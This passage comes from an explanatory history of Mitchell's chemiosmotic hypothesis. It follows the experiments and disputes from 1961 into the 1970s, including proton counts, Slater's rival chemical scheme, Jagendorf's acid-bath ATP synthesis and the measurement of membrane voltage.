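He also admitted that his first guesses about the direction and number of protons had needed revision. The 1961 paper described the inside of the mitochondrion as acidic and positive, but experiments showed that it is alkaline and negative. The equation also assumes one proton per ATP, which at the 220 mV of the textbook example would leave about 2,000 ADP for every ATP. With two protons per ATP, the ratio of protons in the equation is squared, and the same 220 mV gives about two ATP for each ADP. Mitchell's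 revised version used two, and the number rose again in later disputes.

Mitchell maintained that these corrections left the principle unchanged. That is fair for the direction, because the hypothesis requires the chain and the ATPase to push protons the same way, and they still do if both are reversed. An experimenter could refute the corrected version as easily as the original. His claim is weaker for the number of protons, because a theorist who can choose it freely can fit almost any measured force. The number constrains the theory only when someone measures the protons and the force independently.

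Getting the direction wrong also spoiled Mitchell's explanation of the sixth awkward fact. When mitochondria split ATP from outside, hydrogen is taken up by DPN (now called NAD), a molecule inside them that carries hydrogen from food to the chain. Mitchell proposed that splitting ATP makes the inside more acidic, and that the extra protons push DPN to take up hydrogen. In fact, splitting ATP moves protons out. The hypothesis could still explain the fact, because a strong enough force can drive electrons backwards along the chain to DPN, but Mitchell had fitted a known fact using a false assumption. He also knew the other five facts before he wrote the paper, which is a reason not to be overly impressed by how well the hypothesis fitted them.

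### What to believe in 1961

Suppose a biochemist reading the paper gave a 50% chance to the proton-moving chain, 30% to the proton-tight membrane and 30% to the reversible ATPase. If these were independent, the chance that all three were true would be 4.5%. That is probably too low, because a cell would gain little by pumping protons across a leaky membrane, so evidence for one part should raise confidence in the others. The percentages are invented, and somebody who took the uncouplers more seriously could reasonably have chosen higher ones. Still, it would have been hard to justify ranking the hypothesis above its rival in July 1961, because the chemical hypothesis had a proven model in the sugar enzyme and biochemists had been looking for the compound for only about eight years.

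A biochemist who thought Mitchell was probably wrong could still reasonably have spent a few weeks checking whether protons moved. The first tests needed only fairly simple equipment, and a positive result would have changed the whole field.

One scientist told Gilbert and Mulkay that someone in every major laboratory had almost certainly read Mitchell's 1961 paper and put it aside as "interesting but eccentric". An American working with the chemical hypothesis recalled that most people could not understand it at first. Mitchell's argument relied on a kind of thermodynamics that few biochemists had learned, and he had published most of his earlier work in journals they did not read. Brown and Simcock report that André Jagendorf, who later became one of Mitchell's first supporters, thought him "a ridiculous and incomprehensible speaker" after first hearing him at a conference in Sweden.

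One British group did take an interest, because it was working on uncouplers and the movement of ions, topics that most of the field considered a side issue. A member of the group told Gilbert and Mulkay that the group did not take the hypothesis seriously at first. It changed its mind as it found that the hypothesis could explain one result after another in its own experiments.

When Mitchell visited Brian Chappell's laboratory in Cambridge in 1962, three other laboratories were claiming to have disproved his hypothesis by isolating the compounds that the chemical hypothesis predicted. Crofts, then a student in Chappell's laboratory, remembers that Mitchell cheerfully criticized their data. But Mitchell could do few experiments of his own in response, because stomach ulcers had forced him to take leave from Edinburgh. He eventually resigned and spent the next two years turning Glynn, a derelict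 country house in Cornwall, into a home and private laboratory, where he and Moyle began research in the autumn of 1964.

A map in the hall at Glynn marked the laboratories working on the problem in 1967. Brown and Simcock describe many white pins for those that rejected the hypothesis and three red ones for those that accepted it: Glynn itself, Jagendorf's laboratory in Baltimore and Vladimir Skulachev's in Moscow. Bristol had no red pin, although Chappell and Crofts had also obtained results there that favoured Mitchell, so the map may have slightly understated his support.

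## Proton pumping is measured and the dispute goes on, 1965 to 1971

Mitchell and Moyle published their first counts of the protons that mitochondria push out in *Stoichiometry of Proton Translocation through the Respiratory Chain and Adenosine Triphosphatase Systems* (1965), about a year after starting work at Glynn. Their longer study, *Respiration-driven proton translocation in rat liver mitochondria* (1967), also covered uncouplers. Few biochemists went on to deny that protons came out, but there was still a dispute about what the protons were for.

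### The oxygen pulse

The experiment begins with rat liver mitochondria in a salt solution that contains fuel but no oxygen. Without oxygen to accept electrons at the end of the chain, electron transport stops. The experimenter then injects a small, measured dose of oxygen, about a millionth of a mole of oxygen atoms per gram of mitochondrial protein according to Satish Raut's lay summary of the work. Electrons flow until the oxygen runs out. A pH electrode shows the solution outside the mitochondria becoming slightly more acidic almost at once, then drifting back as protons leak back in.

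The solution has to be weakly buffered, because a buffer binds protons. Suppose 4 millilitres of solution hold 20 milligrams of protein. The dose is then 20 nanomoles of oxygen atoms, and if each atom drives out 6 protons, the solution gains 120 nanomoles of acid. If it takes 2 millimoles of acid per litre to change the pH by one unit, the pH falls by 0.015. With twenty times as much buffer, it would fall by less than 0.001.

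Some protons leak back before the electrode has finished responding, so the recorded peak is too low. Mitchell and Moyle corrected for this by extending the decay curve backwards in time. An experimenter can then convert the pH change into a number of protons by adding a known amount of acid and comparing the two readings.

They counted very nearly 4 protons for each oxygen atom with succinate as fuel, and very nearly 6 with β-hydroxybutyrate. Electrons from β-hydroxybutyrate enter at the start of the chain and pass all three points where biochemists thought the chain stored energy, while electrons from succinate enter later and pass only two. Each point therefore seemed to move 2 protons. Biochemists also credited each point with one ATP, which implied 2 protons per ATP.

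Mitchell and Moyle (1968), in *Proton translocation coupled to ATP hydrolysis in rat liver mitochondria*, tested the same number by measuring ATP hydrolysis instead of respiration. They let mitochondria split ATP without oxygen, and almost 2 protons came out for each ATP split. The result could easily have contradicted the hypothesis. If the protons had gone in, the respiratory chain and the ATP-splitting enzyme would have been moving protons in opposite directions. If 4 had come out, the 6 protons from β-hydroxybutyrate would have been enough to make only one and a half ATP, half the accepted yield.

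The agreement was less secure than it looked. Brand (1976) later found that the counts for the chain were too low, because phosphate moving across the membrane had hidden some of the protons. With an inhibitor present, the count rose from 2 to nearly 4 for each point. Mitchell and Moyle had known that phosphate could disturb the recordings, but they attributed the disturbance from added phosphate to a faster leak. They reported that their counts held from pH 5.5 to 8.5 and in different salt solutions, provided the conditions allowed an accurate measurement, a proviso that makes it easy to mistake a consistent error for the true value.

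The first published challenge concerned the two extra protons from β-hydroxybutyrate. In *Chemi-Osmotic Theory of Oxidative Phosphorylation*, Tager, Veldsema-Currie and Slater (1966) questioned whether mitochondria in such an experiment oxidise NADH, the form of NAD that delivers hydrogen to the start of the chain. If they do not, no electrons are passing the first point, and the extra protons must come from somewhere else. Mitchell and Moyle replied that their mitochondria still worked after an hour without oxygen. They suggested that Slater's group had damaged its samples by letting in a little oxygen during the wait, or had missed oxidation that occurred. They also traced the two protons to the part of the chain that the poison rotenone blocks, which is where NADH delivers its hydrogen. This was better evidence than their speculation about Slater's technique, but Slater was not persuaded,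 and in 1967 he published further measurements supporting his objection.

### Adding an uncoupler

Mitchell had suggested in 1961 that uncouplers work by letting protons through the membrane. To test this, he and Moyle gave mitochondria a dose of oxygen in the presence of dinitrophenol, gramicidin or a third uncoupler. The mitochondria released as many protons per oxygen atom as before, but the acidity disappeared faster. They calculated that the extra leak was large enough to account for the whole uncoupling effect.

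A leak would explain both effects of an uncoupler. Normally most of the pumped protons return through the enzyme that makes ATP. When ADP runs out, the enzyme stops, the proton-motive force builds up, and the chain slows because it has to pump protons against that force. An uncoupler gives the protons another way back. The force falls, so the chain speeds up, but too little force remains to make ATP.

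The leak can stop nearly all useful ATP production just by halving the force. With two protons per ATP, Mitchell's equation gives about two ATP for each ADP at 220 mV, but only one ATP for about 2,000 ADP at 110 mV.

In 1968 Hopfer, Lehninger and Thompson reported that uncouplers also let protons through artificial membranes made of phospholipids, the fatty molecules that form the basis of cell membranes. These membranes contained no energy-rich compound for the uncouplers to destroy.

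### A pump on the side

Defenders of the chemical hypothesis could accept all these recordings by adding a pump to their scheme. Scorzato cites Slater's reply of 1967, in which the movement of protons was one more job that the energy-rich compound paid for. The two hypotheses then looked like this:

Chemiosmotic: electron transport → proton difference → ATP

Chemical: electron transport → A~C → ATP, and also A~C → proton difference

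In the second scheme, proton pumping is a side branch of the pathway. The pump moves protons out whenever A~C is available, but a cell could lose the pump and still make ATP.

| What the experimenter does | If the proton difference drives ATP production | If A~C drives both ATP production and a pump |
|---|---|---|
| Adds oxygen | The chain pumps protons out | The chain makes A~C, which pumps protons out |
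| Waits for the oxygen to run out | Protons leak back | Protons leak back |
| Adds an uncoupler | Protons leak back faster, leaving too little force to make ATP | Protons leak back faster, and pumping them out again uses up the A~C |
| Adds ATP without oxygen | The enzyme runs backwards and pumps protons out | ATP turns C back into A~C, which pumps protons out |

Mitchell and Moyle had measured the first step of the chemiosmotic scheme, in which electron transport moves protons across the membrane. The dispute was about the second step, in which the protons flow back and drive ATP synthesis. An electrode in the solution would record the same change whether the protons drove that synthesis or their movement was only a side effect.

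Slater had a good precedent for treating proton pumping as a side branch. Red blood cells use ATP to pump sodium out, and in 1966 Garrahan and Glynn drove that pump backwards and made ATP. Nobody concluded that red blood cells get their ATP from sodium. A reversible pump can exist in a membrane without being the cell's main source of energy.

Critics also offered a simpler explanation of the uncoupler experiments, that uncouplers destroy the energy-rich compound directly. Mitchell and Moyle replied that if the chain makes this compound, A~C, and A~C drives the pump, then destroying it should reduce the number of protons that come out. The initial count did not change, so they concluded that no compound sensitive to uncouplers lies between the chain and the pump. A critic could still suppose that the pump uses A~C before the uncoupler reaches it, but would then have to explain why the same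 uncoupler reaches it in time to prevent ATP production.

The version in the table, where the leak drains A~C through the pump, survives this argument, but it adopts Mitchell's account of what an uncoupler does to the membrane. The uncoupler experiments also made it hard to believe that uncouplers destroy A~C directly. Scorzato, following the philosopher Marcel Weber, understates these results by treating the experiments as neutral because both hypotheses needed an extra assumption to explain them.

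### How much a shared prediction is worth

Wang (1972) argued in *On the Coupling of Electron Transport to Phosphorylation* that finding a proton difference does not favour the chemiosmotic hypothesis over the chemical one, because chemical reactions can also change concentrations and voltages. Wang also argued that finding an energy-rich compound would not prove the chemical hypothesis, because a proton difference could supply the energy to make one.

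Wang was right that the evidence could not settle the matter. It fit both hypotheses, but it still favoured Mitchell's, because his required the protons to move and the chemical hypothesis only allowed it. Suppose a biochemist in 1964 gave Mitchell a 10% chance of being right, and thought there was a 20% chance that mitochondria would pump protons if a chemical intermediate made their ATP. Seeing the pumping should then raise the biochemist's estimate that Mitchell was right from 10% to 36%.

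Someone who expected a pump under either hypothesis would change their estimate less. Biochemists already knew that mitochondria use energy to take up positive ions such as calcium and potassium, and something has to balance the charge. If that makes the chance of a pump 50% under the chemical hypothesis, the 10% rises only to 18%. These percentages are invented, but two careful people could have disagreed about them in 1967, and the oxygen pulses alone would have convinced neither of them.

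Wang did propose a measurement on which the hypotheses should differ. If light moves a fixed number of protons across a chloroplast membrane, then adding buffer makes the resulting pH difference smaller, and less energy is stored. The energy goes roughly as

(number of protons moved)² / amount of buffer

Wang's group found that the stored energy rose steeply as the buffer increased, and Wang concluded that most of it could not be in a proton difference, which depends on the number of protons staying fixed. If twice as much buffer allowed twice as many protons to accumulate, the formula would give twice the energy. Wang used very short periods of light and assumed that the number of protons depended only on the number of electrons. But a growing pH difference can also slow the electrons and push protons back out, and extra buffer would reduce both effects.

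### Slater's sixteen difficulties

In 1967 Slater had mostly listed objections to Mitchell. One was that Britton Chance and Leena Mela had found no release of protons from mitochondria that had food and oxygen but no ADP. That result alone does not contradict the chemiosmotic hypothesis, because in a steady state protons leak in as fast as the chain pumps them out. But under the hypothesis there should still be a large standing difference across the membrane, and Slater could fairly say that evidence for it was lacking.

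Four years later he was more even-handed. Slater (1971), in *The coupling between energy-yielding and energy-utilizing reactions in mitochondria*, set eight difficulties for his own hypothesis beside eight for Mitchell's. In plainer words, they were:

| | Chemical hypothesis | Chemiosmotic hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody has found A~C in mitochondria that have food and oxygen but no ADP | Nobody has found a large enough voltage in them |
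| 2 | A compound that yields 17 kilocalories per mole is unlikely | No known membrane, natural or artificial, has a voltage of 370 mV |
| 3 | It does not explain why the chain has so many carriers | Nothing shows that carriers of hydrogen and of electrons alternate along the chain |
| 4 | It needs an added proton pump to explain how mitochondria take up positive ions | Nothing shows that protons cross unless other positive ions are present |
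| 5 | It gives the membrane too small a role | It neglects recent work on the chain's iron-containing haem proteins |
| 6 | It does not explain why uncouplers make artificial membranes conduct electricity | It does not explain why some uncouplers do not conduct protons |
| 7 | Immature mitochondria without a chain still exchange phosphate with ATP, and uncouplers stop them | Nothing supports two mobile ions in Mitchell's scheme for making ATP |
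| 8 | ADP, uncouplers and inhibitors do not act at one particular point of the chain | It does not explain how quickly coenzyme Q loses electrons when ADP arrives |

The equal length of the columns is misleading. Rows 3, 5 and 7 of Mitchell's column concern his detailed proposals for the chain and the enzyme, which could be wrong even if protons carry the energy. The second row gives the same difficulty twice, because 370 mV acting on two protons supplies 17 kilocalories per mole. A third proton per ATP would lower the required voltage to about 250 mV.

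The immature mitochondria in row 7, which come from yeast grown without oxygen, were probably the worst problem for the original chemical hypothesis. In Slater's 1953 scheme, the energy-rich compound, A~C, contains A, a member of the electron transport chain. These mitochondria have no chain, so they cannot make A~C. Yet they still split and remake ATP, exchanging its phosphate for phosphate from the solution, and an uncoupler still stops the exchange. Whatever the uncoupler acts on must therefore exist without the chain. Mitchell could say that the enzyme pumps protons out as it splits ATP and makes ATP again as they return, and that the uncoupler lets them return another way. A defender of the chemical hypothesis could propose a second energy-rich compound without A, but that added another substance that nobody had found.

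In row 4, Slater counted the proton pump as a weakness in his own side's case. He called it an ad hoc hypothesis, one added to fit a particular observation. The side-effect reply of 1967 had depended on that pump.

The matching objection to Mitchell is weaker than it sounds, because very few protons have to leave before the voltage holds back the rest. If a milligram of protein has 400 square centimetres of inner membrane, with a capacitance of one microfarad per square centimetre, then roughly 0.8 nanomoles of protons would produce 200 mV, but the usual dose of oxygen should release 6 nanomoles with β-hydroxybutyrate. The other protons can get out only if something replaces their charge. Mitchell and Moyle therefore needed valinomycin in the ATP experiment, to let potassium flow in. The chemiosmotic hypothesis predicts that an electrode will detect few protons unless another ion balances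 their charge. A pump that exchanges protons for potassium would give the same result, so the observation could not decide between the two.

Apart from the missing voltage, row 6 was the most serious item in Mitchell's column, because an uncoupler that does not carry protons looks like a counterexample to the claim that uncouplers work by carrying them. Mitchell's postulate about ion carriers offered a possible explanation. A substance that lets potassium in would reduce the voltage, and if one of the membrane's own carriers then exchanged that potassium for protons, protons would leak across the membrane in two steps. This is plausible, but it had to be tested for each substance. If a theorist could always find such a route, the explanation of uncouplers would be impossible to refute.

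### The missing decade

Short accounts tend to leave out how long the hypothesis took to be tested and accepted. Raut's summary goes straight from Mitchell and Moyle's reply to Slater's group in 1967 to wide acceptance and the Nobel Prize. Scorzato says Mitchell's group was prompted to do its tests by the acid-bath experiment of 1966, in which chloroplasts made ATP in the dark from an imposed acid gradient. But the first proton counts had been published in 1965. General acceptance came about a decade after those counts, and Mitchell still cited rival proposals from 1977 in his Nobel lecture.

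Careers and pride explain some of the delay in accepting the hypothesis, but a biochemist with neither at stake could reasonably have withheld judgment in 1967, because experiments had not yet shown that the pumped protons make ATP. By 1971, the results from artificial membranes and yeast had made it harder to justify holding out for the original A~C intermediate. It was still reasonable to doubt that the proton-motive force was large enough to drive ATP synthesis.

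Crofts remembers that the evidence already looked overwhelming to Mitchell's supporters around 1969, when Guy Greville published a long review that established the hypothesis as a serious challenge. Researchers in photosynthesis accepted the hypothesis earlier than those who worked on mitochondria. Crofts thinks this was partly because they had more training in physical chemistry and partly because they had better evidence. Chloroplasts contain pigments whose colour shifts with the voltage across the membrane, and Jagendorf's laboratory had produced the elegant early demonstrations.

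## ATP made in the dark from an imposed acid gradient

In 1966, André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe at Johns Hopkins University tested whether returning protons make ATP, which an electrode in the solution could not show. They created a proton gradient in spinach chloroplasts without electron transport and checked whether ATP appeared. The idea came from an earlier puzzle in Jagendorf's laboratory, where chloroplasts had kept making ATP briefly after the light went out.

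### Light first, ADP later

Jagendorf and Geoffrey Hind described the puzzle in the symposium volume *Photosynthetic Mechanisms of Green Plants* (National Academy of Sciences, 1963). They first illuminated chloroplasts without all the ingredients for ATP, then switched off the light and added what was missing. The chloroplasts could make ATP in the dark only by using energy left over from the light.

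In 1960, an earlier version of the experiment misled Jagendorf and a colleague into thinking they had found an energy-rich compound containing phosphate. Traces of ADP already in the chloroplasts had turned into ATP in the light, and an enzyme broke this ATP down in the dark. Adding ADP slowed the breakdown, so the samples with added ADP ended up with more radioactive ATP even if they had made no more of it. The researchers had also handled eight samples at a time, so some waited several seconds longer than others.

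For the new version, they illuminated the chloroplasts in a syringe and squirted them into a dark test tube within a fraction of a second. ATP formed from ADP and phosphate that had never been in the light. They found this result in a control they had included "as a gesture in the direction of symmetry and completeness".

They called the stored energy X_E and defined it only by its ability to make ATP in the dark. At pH 8 and room temperature, half of it was gone in half a second. When they kept the chloroplasts at pH 6 during the light stage, it lasted much longer and they got far more ATP. At best, X_E could make about 120 nanomoles of ATP per milligram of chlorophyll, or one ATP for every nine chlorophyll molecules. A substance that abundant should have been easy to detect by a change in colour, but they found no colour change that rose and fell with X_E as they expected.

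In a passage quoted in *André Tridon Jagendorf (1926–2017)* (Govindjee, 2017), Jagendorf recalled that Hind had read Mitchell's 1961 paper and asked whether it could explain X_E. They put chloroplasts in an unbuffered solution and turned on the light. The pH of the solution rose, as it would if the chloroplasts were taking up protons, and fell back in the dark. The change was larger near pH 6 than at pH 8, and much faster with pyocyanine, a dye that speeds up electron transport. X_E had behaved in the same way. The chloroplasts took up as many as 700 nanomoles of protons per milligram of chlorophyll, nearly six protons for each ATP the store could make.

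Jagendorf and Hind did not conclude that Mitchell was right. They pointed out that a small part of the stored energy might go into moving the protons, and that many chemical reactions also change the pH. They could not tell whether X_E was a necessary step in making ATP or "some side pool of extra energy". Slater made much the same argument about mitochondria four years later.

### The acid bath

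Jagendorf and Uribe left out the light stage. They soaked chloroplasts in a solution at pH 4 that contained an organic acid, often succinic acid. The acid entered the thylakoids, closed sacs inside the chloroplast that carry the electron transport chain in their membranes. Then they suddenly raised the pH of the solution to 8 and supplied ADP and radioactive phosphate. The outside of the sacs became alkaline at once, while the inside stayed acidic for a few seconds. ATP formed, although the chloroplasts had been in the dark throughout.

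Textbook accounts disagree about how long the acid soak lasted. Huskey (1999), in *Photophosphorylation is Chemisomotic*, a page based on a biochemistry textbook, gives 60 seconds in the acid and 15 seconds for making ATP. Macmillan's *19.4 A Proton Gradient across the Thylakoid Membrane Drives ATP Synthesis* gives several hours for the soak. The shorter time is much more plausible. In *Kinetics of acid efflux from chloroplasts following the acid-base transition* (1971), chloroplasts lost most of their stored acid within several seconds of the switch to alkali, so they should not need hours to take it up.

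The step from pH 4 to pH 8 is four pH units, or about 240 mV. Mitchell's equation shows whether that is enough. With two protons per ATP, it becomes

[ATP]/[ADP] ≈ 10⁻⁷ × (10⁴)² = 10

so the reaction could continue until there were ten ATP for every ADP. With one proton per ATP, as Mitchell had assumed in 1961, it would stop at one ATP per thousand ADP. With two protons and a step of only three units, it would stop at one ATP for every ten ADP. The yield should therefore depend heavily on the size of the step.

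Jagendorf recalled that the amount of ATP depended more on the difference in pH between the two stages than on the pH of either one, and this result convinced him. It is hard to explain if acid had simply activated an enzyme, or if a reaction happened to run well at pH 8, because then the absolute pH should have mattered most.

Poisons that block electron transport made little difference to the ATP yield, which is evidence against the chloroplasts having used their electron transport chain in some hidden way. Uncouplers stopped the synthesis, as expected if it depended on the imposed proton difference.

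Succinic acid was a slightly awkward choice, because mitochondria use it as fuel and it is a product of the enzyme that had misled Boyer. A sceptic could reasonably wonder whether the chloroplasts were getting chemical energy from it. But other organic acids also worked, and it was unlikely that all of them were fuels or formed the same energy-rich compound.

These acids could all cross the membrane and carry a supply of protons with them. The free protons inside the sacs would have run out almost immediately. A litre of solution at pH 4 contains only 0.1 millimoles of free protons, but 10 millimoles of succinic acid in that litre can release about 16 millimoles more as the pH rises to 8. An acid that stayed outside, or that had already given up its protons at pH 4, would not have helped much.

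### A hundred ATP per chain

The chloroplasts made about 100 ATP for each molecule of cytochrome f, a protein present at roughly one per electron transport chain. In Slater's 1953 scheme, every molecule of the energy-rich compound A~C contains a carrier from the chain, so a chloroplast cannot store more A~C than it has carriers. If a chain had ten carriers, all in the form of A~C when the alkali was added, they could make ten ATP. Without electron transport to regenerate the A~C, synthesis would then stop, leaving about 90 ATP unexplained.

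A small burst of electron transport could not have made up the shortfall either. Changing the pH alters how strongly some carriers hold their electrons, so a few electrons might have moved even in the dark. But in other experiments in the National Academy of Sciences volume, chloroplasts made about one ATP for every two electrons that passed along the chain. Making 100 ATP per chain would have taken about 200 electrons, far more than each chain has in reserve without light.

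Jagendorf and Hind had seen the same difficulty in 1963. They measured one ATP for every nine chlorophylls, and a chloroplast has several hundred chlorophylls for each electron transport chain, so the store could already make dozens of ATP per chain. They concluded that X_E could not be a compound of a carrier such as cytochrome f. They did not rule out plastoquinone, a small and much more common carrier, although they had seen hardly any change at the wavelength where it absorbs light.

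The yield rules out a stock of A~C made in advance, but not a compound that forms and splits repeatedly as the protons flow. A hundred ATP in 15 seconds is about seven per second, which would be easy for most enzymes, so one molecule of A~C per chain could have been enough if the proton difference kept remaking it. Slater's 1967 version, in which A~C drives a proton pump, allows for this, because an acid bath could run the pump backwards to make A~C, which could then be used to make ATP. But anyone who explained the result this way had to accept that a proton difference can supply the energy for ATP, which in 1961 had been one of the least supported parts of Mitchell's proposal.

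### Can and does

The acid bath showed that a proton difference imposed by an experimenter is sufficient to drive ATP synthesis, but not that a chloroplast in sunlight makes its ATP that way. The electron transport chain might normally make ATP through the proposed chemical intermediate A~C, and the proton pump might run backwards to make ATP only under the experiment's unusual conditions, as the sodium pump of red blood cells can be made to do.

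The imposed gradient of four pH units is much larger than the 1.0 to 1.5 units that *Electrometric and Electron Paramagnetic Resonance Measurements* gives as a minimum for working chloroplasts. Later experiments with imposed gradients found a sharp threshold, usually around 150 mV, below which no ATP formed. If the natural force is below that, the explanation is incomplete. The estimate of the natural force may be too low, or protons may collect close to the membrane, where measurements of the whole inner space miss them.

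An acid bath acidifies the water on one side of the membrane, so it shows only that protons in the water can reach the enzyme and drive it. It does not show whether protons take that route during normal work or a shorter one, along the membrane or inside it, as Williams had proposed. Archbold, Farrington and colleagues (1979) looked for protons entering the surrounding solution while rat liver mitochondria made ATP and found no sign of them. Dilley (2004), in *On why thylakoids energize ATP formation using either delocalized or localized proton gradients*, argues that chloroplasts can use both routes. *An update of the chemiosmotic theory as suggested by possible proton currents* calls the acid-bath results particularly influential but proposes that the protons move inside the membrane.

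To show that a proton difference does drive ATP synthesis, and not only that it can, an experimenter has to interfere with the difference while the electron transport chain is making it. In Berlin in 1969, Wolfgang Junge, Hartmut Schröder and Bernd Rumberg gave chloroplasts groups of one to three short flashes of light. Junge (2004), in *Protons, proteins and ATP*, recalls that they added just enough valinomycin for potassium to leak through the membrane as easily as protons passed through the enzyme that makes ATP. The amount of ATP made per group of flashes fell by half.

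This is what Mitchell's hypothesis predicts. If the charge has two equally easy paths, half should go through each, and only the half that goes through the enzyme makes ATP. The A~C explanation gives no particular reason for the loss to be one half at exactly that leak. Its defenders could say that the leak made the pump work harder and so used up some of the compound, but the loss would then depend on how fast the pump ran and how much A~C there was.

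The same work gave 3.3 protons per ATP, at a time when nearly everyone believed the number was two. With 3.3 protons, by Mitchell's equation, a natural proton-motive force of about 127 mV, rather than 210 mV, would be enough to keep ATP and ADP at equal levels.

### Mitochondria and bacteria

A biochemist who studied respiration could accept the acid-bath result for plants without applying it to mitochondria. Mitchell's group tried the experiment on mitochondria within months and published the result in *Synthesis of Adenosine Triphosphate by a Protonmotive Force in Rat Liver Mitochondria* (Reid, Moyle and Mitchell, 1966). The pH shift has to go the other way because a mitochondrion makes its ATP on the inside, which is the alkaline side. The experimenter starts with alkaline mitochondria and suddenly acidifies the solution around them.

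The experiment is also harder, because the charge of the first protons to enter holds back the rest. Adding valinomycin can prevent this by letting potassium out as protons come in. If there is much more potassium inside than outside, its outflow also makes the inside negative, adding a voltage to the pH difference.

In 1974 Peter Maloney, Eva Kashket and Hastings Wilson used potassium to impose a voltage on living bacteria. They put the cells in a solution without potassium and added valinomycin. Potassium flowed out, the inside became negative, and the cells made ATP. One of the species, *Streptococcus lactis*, lives by fermenting sugar and normally has no working electron transport chain, so it lacks the A needed to make A~C.

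Their controls showed that the ATPase was responsible. The bacteria made no ATP after treatment with a chemical that blocks this enzyme, and neither did a mutant of *E. coli* that lacked it. Potassium in the surrounding solution, which reduces the voltage, lowered the yield, and so did an uncoupler. Two years later Horst Witt's group in Berlin applied an external electric field to artificial vesicles containing the chloroplast enzyme, and according to Junge these made ATP too. By then experimenters had driven ATP synthesis with a pH difference, a flow of potassium and an electric field, which have little in common except that each can push protons through the enzyme.

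### Why photosynthesis researchers changed their minds first

Chloroplasts were unusually well suited to testing Mitchell's hypothesis. Their proton-motive force is mainly a pH difference, which researchers could create with two buffers and check with an ordinary electrode. The voltage across a mitochondrial membrane was much harder to impose or measure. Researchers could also start and stop electron transport in chloroplasts by turning a light on and off, which is how Jagendorf and Hind came across the stored energy.

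Recollections differ on when opinion changed. Dilley, a photosynthesis researcher, writes that people studying cellular energy widely accepted the hypothesis by the early 1970s. Donald Ort, then a graduate student working on chloroplasts, told Govindjee that it was still under debate, although he considered Jagendorf's experiments its definitive proof. Junge remembers that the majority, who worked on mitochondria and bacteria, accepted the hypothesis late and paid little attention to the Berlin results because those relied on pigments their material lacked.

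Slater's group knew about the acid bath, since Tager and colleagues cited it in October 1966. Yet Slater did not include it in his 1971 list of eight difficulties for the chemical hypothesis. His article was about mitochondria, and a reversible pump could explain the acid bath result. But he had counted that pump as a weakness of his own hypothesis, and the acid bath made him depend on it more.

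## Measuring the membrane voltage: electrodes against indirect methods

The acid-bath experiment did not show whether a working membrane ever builds up enough force to make ATP. Slater doubted that it did in 1971, partly because Mitchell's hypothesis seemed to need an unprecedented membrane voltage of 370 mV.

The figure follows from the energy that Slater thought a mitochondrion must supply to make ATP, 17 kilocalories (about 71,100 joules) per mole. A mole of protons carries 96,485 coulombs of charge, and energy divided by charge gives voltage. If one proton had to make each ATP, the force on it would have to be 71,100 / 96,485 = 0.737 volts, or 737 mV. Dividing the energy among more protons lowers the required force to 369 mV for two, 246 mV for three and 184 mV for four.

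The energy figure was uncertain too. Slater had used 15.6 kilocalories in 1967, according to Silva (2020), in *Response to “Molecular-level understanding of biological energy coupling and transduction”*, who gives about 13 as the usual figure today. The force required, in millivolts, is then:

| Energy per mole of ATP | 2 protons | 3 protons | 4 protons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 kilocalories | 369 | 246 | 184 |
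| 15.6 kilocalories | 338 | 226 | 169 |
| 13 kilocalories | 282 | 188 | 141 |

Mitchell was still defending two protons per ATP in 1971, so the objection was fair to the hypothesis as he then stated it. The general idea could still hold, because a higher proton count, which later measurements supported, roughly halves the required force. The pH difference also supplies part of that force. Even so, the hypothesis requires a large voltage in mitochondria, negative on the inside, that appears when electrons flow and collapses when someone adds an uncoupler.

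### Ions that follow the voltage

Most estimates of the voltage came from charged substances that can cross the membrane, as potassium can when valinomycin is present, because the voltage determines how they distribute between the two sides. In 1969 Mitchell and Moyle used potassium this way, also measured the pH difference, and estimated a total force of about 230 mV in mitochondria that had food and oxygen but no ADP. A force of 230 mV acting on two protons supplies only 10.6 kilocalories per mole of ATP, so the estimate did not answer Slater's objection.

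Potassium also had a drawback. Mitochondria contain a lot of it, and a defender of the chemical hypothesis could suppose that the energy-rich compound drove a potassium pump. Potassium would then build up inside even without a membrane voltage.

In Moscow, Efim Liberman and Vladimir Skulachev avoided this problem by using synthetic ions, bulky organic molecules whose charge is surrounded by carbon groups. These groups let the ions dissolve in the fatty part of the membrane and cross it without valinomycin. Cells don't encounter such molecules in nature, so a mitochondrion is unlikely to have a pump for them. Working mitochondria took up the positive ions, while fragments of the inner membrane that had closed up inside out took up the negative ones. A voltage explains both results, because turning the membrane inside out reverses the voltage's sign. Explaining them with pumps would require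 one pump that accepted several unrelated positive ions and another that did the same for negative ions in the inverted fragments.

By 1979 researchers had an electrode that responds to one of these synthetic ions, tetraphenylphosphonium, or TPP⁺. The electrode stays outside the mitochondria and measures how much TPP⁺ disappears from the surrounding liquid, and the experimenter calculates the voltage from that loss. For mitochondria without ADP, the calculated voltage was about 180 mV. TPP⁺ crossed the membrane about 15 times as fast as dibenzyldimethylammonium, another synthetic ion, yet the mitochondria accumulated roughly equal amounts of the two. This is the expected result if the voltage alone determines how much of each ion accumulates, since the speed of crossing affects only how long that takes.

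Inside-out fragments from ox hearts gave similar totals. In one solution their voltage was 145 mV, with a pH difference of at most half a unit. In another the voltage was 90 mV, but the pH difference was 1.6 units, for a total of about 185 mV. When the experimenters added nitrate, a negative ion that can cross the membrane, the voltage fell and the pH difference grew. Mitchell's hypothesis predicts both changes, since nitrate cancels some of the charge.

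### How wrong could the ions be?

The biochemist Douglas Kell has argued since the 1980s that the real voltage is too small to make ATP. In *Localized Protonic Coupling*, Kell (1986) pointed out that almost every likely error in the ion methods makes the voltage look larger than it is. Two years later he went through the assumptions one at a time.

To convert a measured amount of TPP⁺ into a concentration, an experimenter needs to know the volume inside the mitochondria. Many use a standard figure. *Mild hypothermia during the reperfusion phase protects mitochondrial bioenergetics against ischemia-reperfusion injury*, a 2019 paper on liver transplants, assumes 1.1 microlitres per milligram of protein. If the true volume were twice that, the concentration inside would be half as high and the voltage 18 mV lower. The calculation also assumes that the ion behaves the same way in the crowded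 interior as in the liquid outside, and a twofold difference there would also change the calculated voltage by 18 mV.

Ions that stick to the membrane cause more trouble. Experimenters can measure how much sticks to non-respiring mitochondria and subtract it. In bacteria, this correction can sharply lower the estimate, to well below 150 mV. But more may stick when the membrane is working, and correcting for that would require already knowing the voltage.

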